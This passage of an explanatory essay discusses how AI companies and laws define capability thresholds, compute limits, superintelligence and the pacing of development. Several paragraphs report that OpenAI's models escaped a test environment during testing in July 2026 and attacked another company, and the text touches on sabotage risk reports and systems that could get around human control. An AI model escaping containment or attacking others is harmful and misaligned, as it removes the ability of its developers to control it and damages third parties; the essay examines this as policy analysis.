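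Even a capability threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's previous policy had a threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out involved judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised sabotage risk reports for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to deal with the uncertainty, because the safeguard no longer depended on a disputed judgment.

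There was a similar dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked another company, people disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold, even though it was clear what they had done. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also reports the view that the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

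A few weeks later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard for a safety policy because it requires a company to put safeguards in place while the danger is still uncertain, rather than wait for proof that the model is dangerous.

A company can also cross a threshold without having to do very much. In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to keep its own risks low regardless of what competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, carry out ambitious security projects,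 and publish a report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It could still choose to pause, but crossing the threshold doesn't require it to.

The rate and loop triggers are more directly related to how much warning people will get. In Burtsev's model, the same AGI threshold can come six months or seventy years before superintelligence. But the companies that would have to slow down also measure their own acceleration. The critique of OpenAI's red line reports that AI self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. In the early Microsoft contract, too, the party with money at stake made the judgment, but here the financial incentive is to say that the trigger hasn't been met.

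### What do laws define?

The main AI laws don't use AGI as a trigger, so they don't depend on its definition. The European Union's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

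An operation count measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. It is easy to check, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. But a threshold based on it becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in about two years by one that takes 10²⁵. California's law wouldn't cover the new model unless legislators had lowered the threshold.

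California's law also defines "catastrophic risk" by the harm an incident could cause, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic deliberately uses the term in its ordinary sense in its safety policy and addresses the legal definition in separate documents. The same term can therefore have a different meaning in a company's voluntary promises than in its legal duties.

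At least one American bill does define superintelligence: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could get around human control. The first two conditions are capability thresholds, and many people would call a system that met them AGI. The third concerns self-modification, but it doesn't require the system to improve continually. The word "potentially" makes the definition hard to apply, because a developer would struggle to prove that its system could never change itself in this way.

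### Making speed the object of policy

In 2026, leading AI companies began to treat the speed of development as something to control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the July attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. The policy concerned speed, but an incident and a capability threshold triggered it, so a company can decide to pause and fix a problem without knowing how fast it is progressing.

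Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need agreement between competitors, for the reason Anthropic gives in its safety policy.

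An agreement to limit the pace of improvement would need a shared measure of pace. Otherwise, one company could count index points and another could count hours, and both could claim to be keeping to the same limit. A limit based on released models would also miss progress at a company that kept its best model for its own research. Evaluators inside the company could compare unreleased models and see how much work they do, which would make it easier to check both the rate of improvement and whether there is a self-sustaining loop.

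Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce. Companies could agree on a maximum size for a training run, for example, and an inspector could count the chips. Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to limits on computing power. But such limits would do less to slow a loop driven mainly by better software.

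### If nothing happens on the day

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers shouldn't plan around AGI at all. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon. Nobody who saw the explosion could doubt that the bomb worked, and it had immediate military importance. AGI has no comparable test, and they don't expect any level of ability to have sudden effects on the economy.

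Their main reason is that useful technology spreads slowly. Companies have to turn a model into products, and their customers have to learn what it does well, change how they work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the building and the work around it. If AGI spread in a similar way, a government could infer very little from its arrival about employment or growth over the next few years.

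This is a strong argument against treating a capability threshold as the date of an economic transformation. It is a weaker argument against an improvement loop, because a laboratory can use its own AI without waiting for hospitals, banks or schools to adopt it. The staff already know the technology, and the company can change its working methods in weeks. In one example of very fast adoption, OpenAI reports that coding agents' share of its research computing grew a hundredfold in six months.

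Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that laboratories have bottlenecks too, such as chips and human review, and that even if a loop produced a much more capable system, other organisations would need time to put it to use. The reply is convincing for most economic benefits, but some dangers don't depend on adoption. The models that attacked another company in July did so during OpenAI's own testing, before any customer had chosen to use them for that purpose.
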